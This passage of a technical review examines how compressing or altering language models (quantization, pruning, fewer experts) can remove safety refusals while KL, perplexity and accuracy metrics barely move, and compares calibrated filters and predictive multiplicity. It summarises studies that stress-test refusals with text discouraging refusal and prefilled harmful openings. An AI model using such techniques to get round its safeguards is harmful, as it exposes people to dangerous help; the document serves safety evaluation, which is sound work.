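In the worst case, every position with a margin below *h* flips. Any other position needs a total variation of at least *h*/2 to flip, and the mean total variation limits how many positions can reach that. If the mean is 0.01, at most 10% of positions can have a total variation of 0.1 or more. So if 5% of positions have a margin below 0.2, at most 15% of the top choices can flip. At the usual ratio, only about 1% would.

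No copy exceeded this limit. The median copy reached only 16% of it, so the lemma can't explain why the ratio is so close to one. Felicio's explanation is that most compression methods disturb the scores much like random noise that favours no particular token. A simulation of such noise, using only the original models' probabilities, predicted the ratio with a median error of about 3%.

If so, the ratio could differ for changes that don't resemble such noise, or for models with unusual margins. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested the ratio on a small model that chooses among named options. When they rounded the model's weights, the median ratio was 0.92 on tasks like those in its training data but 1.83 on public benchmarks. When they deleted layers, total variation predicted flips poorly.

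### The predictions that failed

Felicio registered two sets of predictions before collecting the data. The first was about eight of the original 19 models on a new kind of text, computer code.

| Prediction for code | Models for which it held |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as a power of KL, with an exponent in the earlier range | 8 of 8 |
| The median ratio of flips to total variation is between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
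| The ratio of total variation to the root of KL, taken token by token, stays in its earlier range | 4 of 8 |
| The Jensen factor predicts the conversion from KL to flips within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of alteration stays within 5.5% of a shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |

The range for total variation was wide, but the measured ratios were all between 0.98 and 1.05. The last prediction was stricter than the original claim, and only 38% of the earlier results would have passed it. Even so, some kinds of alteration were off the shared curve by up to 43%. Pruning half of a model's weights spread the divergence over more tokens than most other alterations did, so on code the KL figure understated how far these models were from the original.

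The second set of predictions covered three new models, four kinds of text and several compressed versions in use. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of 38 of these versions. But on code the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. Too many of Mistral-Nemo's altered copies also fell outside the expected range on code and natural text.

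Felicio then used each model's results on one kind of text to predict its flips on another. With total variation, the median error was just under 10% for two models but 15.6% for Mistral-Nemo, above the registered limit of 10%. With KL, the errors were 34 to 53%. Total variation was much more reliable than KL, but the ratio isn't constant for every model.

Total variation also worked in speculative decoding, a practical application in which a small, fast model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. Without random sampling, the larger model accepts a token only if the token is its own top choice. Total variation predicted the acceptance rate with mean errors of 1.1 to 2.4%. Predictions from KL were off by 2.5 to 5.1% on word problems and by about 18 to 22% on code.

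### Equal divergence can mean very different damage

Neither KL nor total variation shows whether the changed decisions are better or worse. Felicio pruned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by two methods until both copies had a divergence of 0.10 nats from the original on mathematical word problems. The two copies had nearly the same flip rate. One method, which removes the weights closest to zero, lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points. The other, Wanda, chooses weights based on both their size and how strongly the model uses them, and it raised accuracy by 4.8 points.

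In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether KL can help users choose between compressed versions of a model, and found a similar problem. They evaluated 28 versions of a Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a programming model, on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Across all versions, larger divergences went with lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the versions closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero.

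The researchers set the cutoff for "closest" at a point where the correlation was no longer significant, so the weak correlation is partly a result of that choice. But the correlations were also weak when they selected all versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score. Those groups contained only 18 and 22 versions, so a modest correlation could still exist.

KL tracked how many answers switched between right and wrong. Among the versions closest to the original, the rank correlation between KL and the number of switches was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. KL mainly reflects the total number of switches, whereas the change in a benchmark score depends on how many more answers became right than became wrong. A developer who sees a small divergence can expect few changes but doesn't know how many of them are harmful.

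Measuring the divergence separately for each prompt helped little. Nikolić and colleagues paired one Qwen version with each of five others and looked at programming problems that only one of the two had solved. Choosing the version with the lower divergence on each problem picked the successful one in 42 to 49% of cases, slightly worse than chance.

### What Pinsker's inequality guarantees

The results so far describe what usually happens. Pinsker's inequality gives a limit that always holds, for any two probability distributions:

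total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

Pinsker's inequality applies to refusals when KL is the divergence between two models' distributions over complete responses to one prompt. Some of these responses count as compliance. The total variation between the distributions is the largest difference in the probability of any event, and it is at most √(KL / 2), so the chance of compliance can't change by more than that. This holds wherever the judge draws the line between refusal and compliance, as long as the same text always gets the same label.

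| KL divergence over complete responses | Largest change in the chance of compliance |
|---|---|
| 0.0008 nats | 2 percentage points |
| 0.01 nats | 7.1 points |
| 0.1 nats | 22.4 points |
| 0.5 nats | 50 points |
| 2 nats or more | no limit |

The divergence in this table is measured over whole responses, whereas developers usually publish a per-token average. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) defines it as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to a whole response, averaged over many responses sampled from the first model. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small per-token divergences add up. If every token contributes 0.01 nats, a response of 200 tokens reaches 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much the two models' response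 distributions can differ.

A different formula, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, still gives a limit at 2 nats. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) states it as total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). At 2 nats the limit is 93 percentage points, which is too high to be reassuring.

A tighter limit is available when the reference model rarely complies. Suppose it complies with a dangerous request in 1% of samples, and the divergence over complete responses is 0.01 nats. Pinsker's inequality allows the changed model to comply in up to 8.1% of samples. But sorting the responses into two groups, refusal and compliance, can't increase the KL divergence, so the two-option formula must give 0.01 nats or less. Solving it numerically shows that the changed model can comply in at most about 3.1% of samples. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection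 under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends solving for the limit numerically because the result is tighter than Pinsker's inequality, and gives a refined inequality for rare events.

Pinsker's inequality uses the KL divergence to limit how much a probability can change, but a small change can still flip the top choice. When the probability of refusal falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the limit and the actual change are both two percentage points. An operator who always uses the more probable option would then get compliance every time instead of refusal.

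Applying the limit to a prompt also requires the divergence for that prompt, not just the average. An average of 0.001 nats over 1,000 prompts could come from a divergence of 1 nat on one prompt and zero on the rest. For that one prompt, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the chance of compliance only to 71 percentage points.

In practice, the limit from Pinsker's inequality is often far above the actual change. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, therefore prefer to report one minus the total variation. This agreement rate is how often two models would produce the same token if their random draws were coordinated as well as possible. For a version of Llama 3.1 with about 5.6 bits per weight, they measured a mean KL of 0.004 nats and an agreement rate of 99.4%. The total variation was thus 0.006, while Pinsker's inequality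 would have allowed up to 0.045.

### From single tokens to refusals

A developer who can run both models on the relevant prompts doesn't need to estimate flips from a divergence. Felicio points out that counting flips directly takes no more work than measuring a divergence. The estimate is useful mainly to readers who have only a published divergence, and it estimates the number of changed tokens, which may be very different from the number of changed answers.

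Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, show that total variation can differ widely between models even when the same share of their answers changes. They compressed five models to several sizes and measured the total variation of the first token after each question. On a test of physical common sense, the same 4-bit format switched 4.08% of answers between right and wrong in both Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B, but the total variation was 0.215 for Llama and 0.030 for Mistral. This doesn't contradict Felicio's ratio, because the test scored complete answers, often several words long, while the total variation was measured over the whole vocabulary for the first token only.

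In the same study, two small models gave the same answer to every question on a reading test, before and after compression, so their answers never flipped, however much the probabilities changed. Qamar and colleagues also prove that grouping tokens into broader outcomes can't increase total variation. The combined probability of all first words that begin a refusal therefore can't change by more than the total variation at that position. But the first word doesn't always determine whether a response is a refusal.

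Felicio's study also scores single tokens rather than refusals. It uses fixed text, so it doesn't measure what happens after a model chooses a different word. Many token flips leave the decision unchanged, for example when a model writes "cannot" instead of "can't". Others may turn a refusal into compliance, because every later word depends on the earlier ones. A token flip rate of 1% could therefore mean that more or less than 1% of refusals change.

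The study also didn't test fine-tuning, apart from the Gemma models retrained for 4-bit storage. Fine-tuning deliberately pushes a model towards particular responses, so there is less reason to expect its effects to resemble random noise. Felicio says researchers need to check the ratio on fine-tuned models before relying on it.

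## How ordinary text outweighs safety decisions in an average

An average can also hide changes that all go in the same direction, and so don't cancel out, if safety decisions are only a small share of what it covers. This is called *dilution*. Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are dangerous. The reference model refuses all 100, the changed model complies with all 100, and nothing else changes. The flip rate is only 1%, even though every decision on a dangerous prompt has flipped.

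A developer can detect cancellation by pairing the two models' responses and counting flips, but ordinary prompts also dilute the flip rate. To avoid this, the developer has to calculate the rate separately for the dangerous prompts, where it is 100%.

Averaging dilutes KL divergence just as easily. A mean of 0.005 nats over 10,000 prompts is a total of 50 nats. All of it could come from 100 prompts with a divergence of 0.5 nats each, while the other 9,900 don't change. For a choice between refusing and complying, a divergence of 0.5 nats can lower the probability of refusal from 90% to about 43%, close to the maximum change of 50 percentage points that Pinsker's inequality allows. If the operator always takes the more probable option, the model then complies with all 100 prompts.

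### How much a small average allows

Markov's inequality gives the general limit. For any quantity that is never negative:

share of cases at or above *a* ≤ mean / *a*

If a share *s* of the prompts each have a KL divergence of at least *a*, those prompts add at least *s* × *a* to the mean. KL divergence is never negative, so the other prompts can't lower the mean below *s* × *a*. The same reasoning works for total variation, but not for the net change in refusals, where new refusals can cancel out lost ones.

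With a mean of 0.005 nats, the limits are:

| Divergence on a single prompt | Largest possible share of prompts | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats or more | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 nats or more | 1% | 100 |
| 2 nats or more | 0.25% | 25 |
| 5 nats or more | 0.1% | 10 |

Most changes to a model probably spread the divergence more evenly than these worst cases do. But the inequality doesn't rule out the worst cases or show which prompts changed.

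A developer who knows the share *w* of test prompts that are dangerous can also bound the mean divergence on those prompts, which is at most the overall mean divided by *w*. With an overall mean of 0.005 nats, the bound is 0.5 nats if 1% of the prompts are dangerous and 5 nats if 0.1% are. To guarantee a mean of at most 0.01 nats on dangerous prompts that make up 1% of the test, the overall mean would have to be at most 0.0001 nats. Measuring the dangerous prompts separately is much easier.

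Adding ordinary prompts to a test makes dilution worse. If the developer adds 90,000 prompts on which the models agree perfectly, the mean drops from 0.005 to 0.0005 nats, but the same 100 refusals are still at risk.

### Quality scores that include no refusals

Developers often check a compressed model on summaries, questions and programming tasks. These give the model nothing to refuse, so safety decisions have no weight in the average. Kadadekar's study of such checks covered six models from four families, none larger than about 7 billion parameters. It compared 45 compressed versions with six baselines, testing each of the 51 on 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts.

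In the nine versions that Kadadekar calls *hidden-danger*, quality held up while refusal rates fell by at least 10 percentage points. The largest fall was 68 points, in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits with GPTQ. That model's BERTScore, which measures how closely a response matches a reference text, rose by 8.5 points. A developer could not correct for this with a general rule, because in all 36 of Kadadekar's pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, better quality went with better safety in some models and with worse safety in others.

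The compression format made a large difference. GGUF, in the table below, is a file format that people often use to run models on their own computers.

| Format | Versions tested | Hidden-danger versions | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
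| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The number of bits alone is a poor guide, since 4-bit storage had little effect on refusals in one format and a very large effect in two others. Even so, one of the six 4-bit GGUF versions failed the study's overall safety checks.

The last column uses labels from a language model, but the 68-point fall comes from the study's other measure of refusals. The two measures sometimes disagree widely, so the exact size of a fall depends on how refusals are labelled. The main result is more robust, since a second language model relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and none of the hidden-danger versions changed category. No people labelled the responses, and the results may not carry over to larger models.

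#### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Kadadekar also tested whether the wording of refusals could show which versions need a full safety test. Versions that lost many refusals tended to drop their stock opening, begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways and write longer ones. The screen combines four measures of such changes:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
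- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
- the average length of a refusal

The screen flagged 22 of the 45 compressed versions, including all nine hidden-danger versions and a tenth whose 2.1-point drop in quality put it just over the definition's 2-point limit. Kadadekar chose the weights using the same 45 versions. The screen still flagged all ten when Kadadekar refitted the weights without the version being scored. However, the four measures and the cutoff stayed the same, so the screen could do worse on new models.

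The screen also saves less work than it may seem to, because the developer still has to run harmful prompts on both the original and the compressed model to collect refusals from each. The developer could answer the question directly by labelling those responses and counting the flips.

### Perplexity and lost refusals

Perplexity has the same weakness, because developers usually measure it on encyclopedia text, where there is nothing to refuse. Xu and colleagues compared perplexity with refusals in eleven models of 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Five of their results show how much the models differed:

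| Model and cache | Perplexity | Refusal rate on AdvBench | Original refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 5.22 → 5.37 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 7.73 → 7.85 | 99.0% → 98.8% | 0.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | 5.30 → 6.66 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 6.43 → 30.96 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 6.52 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% |

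Perplexity both understated and overstated the loss of refusals. It barely changed for Mistral, which lost many refusals, but rose almost fivefold for LLaMA, which lost few. It was a clear warning sign for Qwen because that model could no longer predict ordinary text either.

Mistral's result combines dilution with cancellation. The model gained about 44 refusals and lost 50, so its refusal rate also hid most of the change. In Yi, by contrast, most flips went one way, so comparing refusal rates would have revealed the problem.

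With a simulated 8-bit cache, five of the eleven models lost no refusals on AdvBench and the worst lost 3.2%. Here too, the number of bits did not determine the loss. Qwen-2.5-7B lost only 0.2% in that test, but 30.3% with one of the 8-bit formats in software that companies use to run models.

#### A small part of the model's internal activity

Xu and colleagues explain the gap between perplexity and refusals by how the model represents text. It represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. Refusal depends on a few directions in the space of these numbers, while predicting ordinary text uses the whole space. Rounding could therefore disturb the directions that refusals depend on without much effect on perplexity.

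Their mathematical argument compares the strength of the signal with the strength of the rounding noise. Let *α* be the average signal energy per dimension in the refusal-related part, divided by the average over the whole space. If the noise is equally strong in every dimension, then:

signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = *α* × signal-to-noise ratio for the whole space

If *α* is 0.01, the ratio is 100 times lower for refusal. The argument works only if this part of the model is small and its refusal signals are unusually weak, because a small part with strong signals would be better protected than average. The paper's figure of 100 to 1,000 times greater vulnerability assumes an *α* of 0.001 to 0.01, but Xu and colleagues did not measure *α*.

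Their experiments give better evidence. When they kept the first two of Qwen's 28 layers at 16 bits and the rest of the cache at 4, the share of lost refusals fell from 90.3% to 1.9%. The same fix helped Mistral much less, reducing its share from 15.2% to 10.4%. Mistral's refusals seem to depend on more of the model, since 12 of its 32 layers each flipped more than a tenth of them when quantized alone to 3 bits.

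Kadadekar looked for a similar pattern in compressed weights, picking out the 5% of neurons in each tested layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Compression caused 1.39 times as much error in these neurons as in the others. This ratio was about the same whether or not a compressed version became dangerous, so it couldn't be used to identify the versions that had lost refusals.

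### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Dilution can also happen within a single response. A refusal often begins with a phrase such as "I cannot" and continues with an explanation. If the opening determines whether the model refuses, most later tokens add little information about that decision, but each counts as much as an opening token in a per-token average.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a refusal from a Llama 2 chat model that is 325 tokens long. Suppose a changed model diverges from the original by 1 nat at each of the first five tokens and not at all afterwards. The divergence over the whole response is 5 nats, which is enough for a nearly complete change of behaviour, but the average per token is only 0.015 nats. If such responses make up 1% of the tokens in a larger test and nothing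 else changes, the average falls to 0.00015 nats.

Qi and colleagues gave two chat models 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its responses, and Gemma opened with a single phrase in 96.7%. To test how much these openings mattered, the researchers gave the same requests to the base models, which had not yet had safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of them. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal for the model to continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words.

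Conversely, when the researchers started the chat models' responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to more than 50%. The first tokens therefore strongly affect whether a response is harmful, but they don't fully determine it.

The KL divergence between each chat model and its base model, measured token by token on harmful answers, was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Six training steps on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and they also changed its predictions most at the start of the response.

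*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found a similar pattern in general conversation. It compared a Llama 2 chat model's responses to 1,000 instructions with what its base model would have predicted at each position. The two models had the same top choice at 77.7% of positions. Across three pairs of chat and base models, only 5 to 7% of the chat model's tokens were outside the base model's top three. The differences shrank as the responses went on. Many of the changed tokens concerned style, but they also included words such as "cannot" and "sorry".

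These two papers compare models before and after training, not before and after compression, and the models are from 2023 and early 2024. Some newer models still fit the description. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Llama 3 8B are concentrated in the very first tokens. But training can change this:

- In *SAVeR²* (2026), researchers trained models to reason about safety before answering. On safety prompts, the divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer.
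- In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first assesses the request and then produces a token that records its decision. The divergence was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision token.

For such models, a test of only the opening words could miss the change. Compressed models also vary in where their responses first differ from the originals. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen's always differed at the first token, while Mistral's first differed anywhere between the first token and the 31st.

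### Running fewer experts

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a change in how a model runs can affect refusals through the opening of a response. It covers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Operators can make such a model faster by running fewer experts per token, and developers of these methods mostly check them on accuracy, perplexity or reasoning tests.

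The researchers tested nine models with 472 harmful requests. They presented each request on its own, with text that discouraged refusal, and with text that dictated the first words of the answer. A language model judged whether each response was harmful. The table gives the results for the seven models in the main analysis, with about two thirds of the usual experts running. Changes are in percentage points, and a plus sign means more harmful responses.

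| Model | Change on plain requests | Original rate with text discouraging refusal | Change with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.0 | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | −0.6 | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +3.4 | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | +0.8 | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.6 | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0 | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | −4.9 | 86.9% | −5.3 |

Accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell by at most 1.8 points in the models with accuracy results, so it did not reveal the increase in harmful responses from Qwen1.5-MoE. With the text discouraging refusal, 101 of that model's responses turned harmful and only about 14 turned safe, so the flips mostly did not cancel out. Two of the seven models became safer, and two others showed no significant change with that text.

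Part of the increase in Qwen1.5-MoE came from how responses were labelled. Human annotators, who didn't know which version had written each response, found a rise of 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful responses and 17.0 points when they included partial help. Rerunning the model changed the rate by at most 2.75 points in any of 84 comparisons, so noise between runs doesn't fully explain the increase. The rate also rose 21.4 points on 889 new requests.

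General damage to the model doesn't explain the result either. A 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, but its rate of harmful responses fell by 8.5 points. The same compression method had removed many refusals from some of Kadadekar's models.

Of the 101 responses that turned harmful, 92 differed from the original at the first token. The researchers then reduced the number of experts only while the model read the prompt and produced that token, and ran all of them afterwards. This reproduced 91% of the increase in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE. When they instead ran all the experts only at the start, at most 0.9 points of the increase remained in any of the three affected models.

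They also traced the change to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Restoring the original position along this direction removed 97% of the first-token increase in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE, while random directions had no such effect. This is stronger support for a small refusal-related part than the ratio Xu and colleagues assumed.

The opening of the response doesn't explain every case. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, one of the two models outside the main analysis, the first token did not account for the increase in harmful responses. Running all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens also failed to protect Ling-lite when the added text specified how the answer should begin. The rate of harmful responses rose by 12.5 points with this measure and by 6.8 points without it.

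### What a direct refusal test would catch

A direct test of refusals would have caught most of these failures, including Kadadekar's nine hidden-danger versions. A developer who compared Qwen1.5-MoE's refusal rates on plain requests would have seen no change, but adding text that discouraged refusal to the same requests would have revealed the problem. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues say that testing all three presentations, 1,416 requests in total, takes only minutes on one graphics card.

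Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache is the exception, because a developer could find its lost refusals only by comparing the responses prompt by prompt.

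## Why two well-calibrated models can decide the same case differently

Developers can also compare two models by how well calibrated they are. Calibration matters when people act on a model's probabilities, for example when an operator blocks every request that a safety filter rates as at least 50% likely to be malicious. Even if an old filter and its replacement are both perfectly calibrated, they can disagree on half of the requests.

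### What calibration measures

To measure how far a model's stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, developers usually use the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

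Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, grouped into two bins by confidence. In the first bin of 600 answers, its average confidence is 90% and 85% are right. In the second bin of 400, its average confidence is 60% and 65% are right. Each bin is off by five percentage points, so the ECE is 5%.

Calibration describes groups of cases. A single case has only one outcome, so nobody can check whether a stated probability of 70% was correct for it. Errors within a group can also cancel out, just as opposite changes in individual decisions cancel out in a refusal rate. If a model assigns a probability of 60% to each of 200 requests, and the true probability is 30% for half of them and 90% for the rest, the group shows no calibration error, although the model is 30 points off on every request.

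### Two calibrated filters that disagree on half of all requests

Suppose the chance that a request is malicious depends on whether it asks for exact quantities and whether it comes from a new account. Each feature appears in half of all requests, independently of the other. A request with neither feature has a 0.2 chance of being malicious, and each feature adds 0.3. One filter checks only whether the request asks for exact quantities, and the other checks only whether the account is new.

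The quantity filter has no information about account age, so it averages over new and old accounts. Among requests for exact quantities, half have a risk of 0.5 and half a risk of 0.8, so the filter outputs 0.65. Among the rest, half have a risk of 0.2 and half a risk of 0.5, so it outputs 0.35. The account filter similarly outputs 0.65 for new accounts and 0.35 for old ones.

| Exact quantities | New account | Requests | True risk | Quantity filter | Account filter | Decision at a cut-off of 0.5 |
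|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 250 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Both allow |
| Yes | No | 250 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Only the quantity filter blocks |
| No | Yes | 250 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Only the account filter blocks |
| Yes | Yes | 250 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Both block |

Both filters are perfectly calibrated, because 65% of the requests each one rates at 0.65 are malicious, as are 35% of those it rates at 0.35. Each blocks 500 of the 1,000 requests and has an accuracy of 65%. But they disagree on 500 requests, as often as they would by chance, so Cohen's kappa is 0.

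If the operator replaces the quantity filter with the account filter, the block rate, accuracy and calibration error all stay the same. Yet the new filter lets through 125 malicious requests that the old one blocked, and blocks 125 others that the old one let through.

A filter that used both features would output 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. It would still be right on only 65% of requests, because half of them have a risk of 0.5, where either decision is wrong half the time. But it would show the operator which requests those are, which neither of the simpler filters can do.

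The two filters disagree because each request belongs to several groups. Of the requests for exact quantities, 65% are malicious, while 35% of requests from old accounts are. Both figures are correct, and a request for exact quantities from an old account belongs to both groups. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it isn't really a problem, since people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups they care about. But an operator's choice of method also determines which requests get blocked.

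### Equally good models that conflict

Researchers have found the same kind of conflict in real data and call it *predictive multiplicity*: several models perform about equally well but make different predictions about individuals. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of it:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one model that performs nearly as well as the baseline.
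- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to a single such model.

Ambiguity is usually larger than discrepancy, because different models can affect different people. Suppose four classifiers are each right on 75 of 100 cases, and any two of them disagree on 50. The discrepancy is then 50%. But if at least two of the four disagree on every case, the ambiguity is 100%.

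The researchers then studied eight US datasets on rearrest and failure to appear in court. They searched exhaustively for simple linear models whose predictions differed as much as possible from those of the most accurate one. On one dataset, a model one percentage point less accurate changed 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people could get a different prediction from at least one model within a percentage point of the best accuracy. This second measure, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets.

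These figures are worst cases, and an ordinary update probably changes fewer decisions. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models on the first dataset by varying the settings of a standard method, they found a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of only 10%. A developer who tries a few alternative models and finds little conflict therefore can't rule out that other models would conflict much more.

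The conflicts also affected some groups more than others. On a dataset about violent crime, 72.9% of African Americans could get a different prediction from a nearly equal model, compared with 37.2% of white people. Adding a second criterion didn't settle the choice of model either. A search for the models with the most equal accuracy across ethnic groups left 102 candidates within one point of the best.

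Marx and colleagues compared yes-or-no predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to probabilities by counting the people whose estimated risk could change by at least a chosen amount.

#### Conflicts after a model update

In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) connected this work to model updates. They trained neural networks on income, credit and mortgage data, and adjusted the networks' probabilities to make them well calibrated. To imitate a small update, they compared a network trained on 95% of the data with one trained on all of it. For a large update, they trained the first network on only half of the data.

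The small update flipped 0.7 to 2.9% of predictions and the large one 4.2 to 5.8%. Overall performance hardly changed. In every case the networks had about an 89% chance of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one.

The researchers also tested whether a developer could foresee these flips by training several versions of the original network on the same data. Those versions disagreed on 73 to 85% of the predictions that flipped in the small update, but on only 47 to 68% of those that flipped in the large one. Networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty were no more stable, and the large update flipped 6.7 to 12% of their predictions.

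### Medical risk scores

Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence, because doctors use risk scores to make decisions about individual patients. In England, guidelines recommend considering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, when a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10%. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019) used the records of about 3.86 million patients to test how much a patient's estimated risk depends on the choice of model.

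The simplest model used the same factors as QRISK2, the score doctors used at the time. The fullest version added other medical conditions, the patient's region and the trend in disease over the years, and it replaced missing measurements with individual estimates instead of averages. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, for women, the simplest model scored 0.86 and the fullest scored 0.87.

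Individual risks changed much more. Among women with a risk of 9 to 10% under the simplest model, the middle 95% had risks between 4.4% and 16.3% under the fullest model. The simplest model's confidence interval for these women was only about 9.1 to 9.9%, because it left out uncertainty about which factors to include.

The table shows how many of 200,000 women moved across the 10% line.

| Risk under the simplest model | Women | Crossed the 10% line under the fullest version |
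|---|---|---|
| 8–9% | 3,080 | 540 (18%) |
| 9–10% | 2,602 | 765 (29%) |
| 10–11% | 2,321 | 1,328 (57%) |
| 11–12% | 2,086 | 906 (43%) |
| 12–13% | 1,849 | 589 (32%) |
| All below 10% | 169,491 | 1,978 (1%) |
| All above 10% | 30,509 | 3,953 (13%) |

In total, 5,931 women crossed the threshold, a flip rate of 3.0%, while the share of women above it fell by only one percentage point.

Some of this disagreement arises because some models are better than others. The largest cause was a fall in cardiovascular disease of about 4% a year, which the simplest model ignored. When Pate and colleagues applied the models to patients registered in 2016, they estimated that 3.8 million of the 6.7 million people above the threshold in England would drop below it, mostly because of this trend. A score that ignores the trend overestimates current risks, and developers can correct that. But even before the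 researchers added the trend, the range for women at 9 to 10% was 7.7 to 16.1%.

#### The luck of the training sample

A person's predicted risk can also change when developers use the same method on data from different patients. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated this by training 1,000 models, each on a new random sample of 100 people. The average predicted risk was fairly stable, between 0.42 and 0.58 for 95% of the models. But one person with a true risk of about 0.5 received predictions from 0.14 to 0.85.

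With 385 people per sample, calibration was much more stable than in smaller samples, but predictions for individuals still varied widely. Even with 5,000 people, predictions for a person with a true risk of 0.5 could be about 0.1 too high or too low.

In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in real data on deaths after a heart attack. They used *bootstrapping*, which draws new samples from the original patients, with repeats, and rebuilds the model on each sample. With 500 patients, the score for ranking patients stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of the rebuilt models, but a patient whose predicted risk was 0.2 in the original model could get anything from about 0 to 0.8. With all 40,830 patients, that range narrowed to 0.15 to 0.25.

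The models built on 500 patients also varied widely in calibration, so a good calibration test on new patients would have shown that some were poorly calibrated. An unstable model can still be useful. Riley and colleagues point out that giving statins to everyone above a risk cut-off may reduce disease in the population, even if the model doesn't reliably identify who is above it.

Models built from very small studies can be severely unstable. *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* used scans of 49 patients to predict who would respond to a drug for a hormone disorder. When the model was rebuilt repeatedly, an average of 26.3% of the rebuilt models classified a given patient differently from the original. For six patients, most of the rebuilt models did.

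### Calibration within many subgroups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called *multicalibration*. It requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every subgroup in a chosen collection, even when subgroups overlap. They were concerned about discrimination. For example, a lender could predict that every member of a disadvantaged group has the group's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the group, but its most reliable borrowers would look riskier than they are.

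In the filter example, the quantity filter fails this test on new accounts because it gives a score of 0.65 to a group of requests of which 80% are malicious. A filter that is calibrated for every combination of the two features has to output 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so any two such filters agree on every request.

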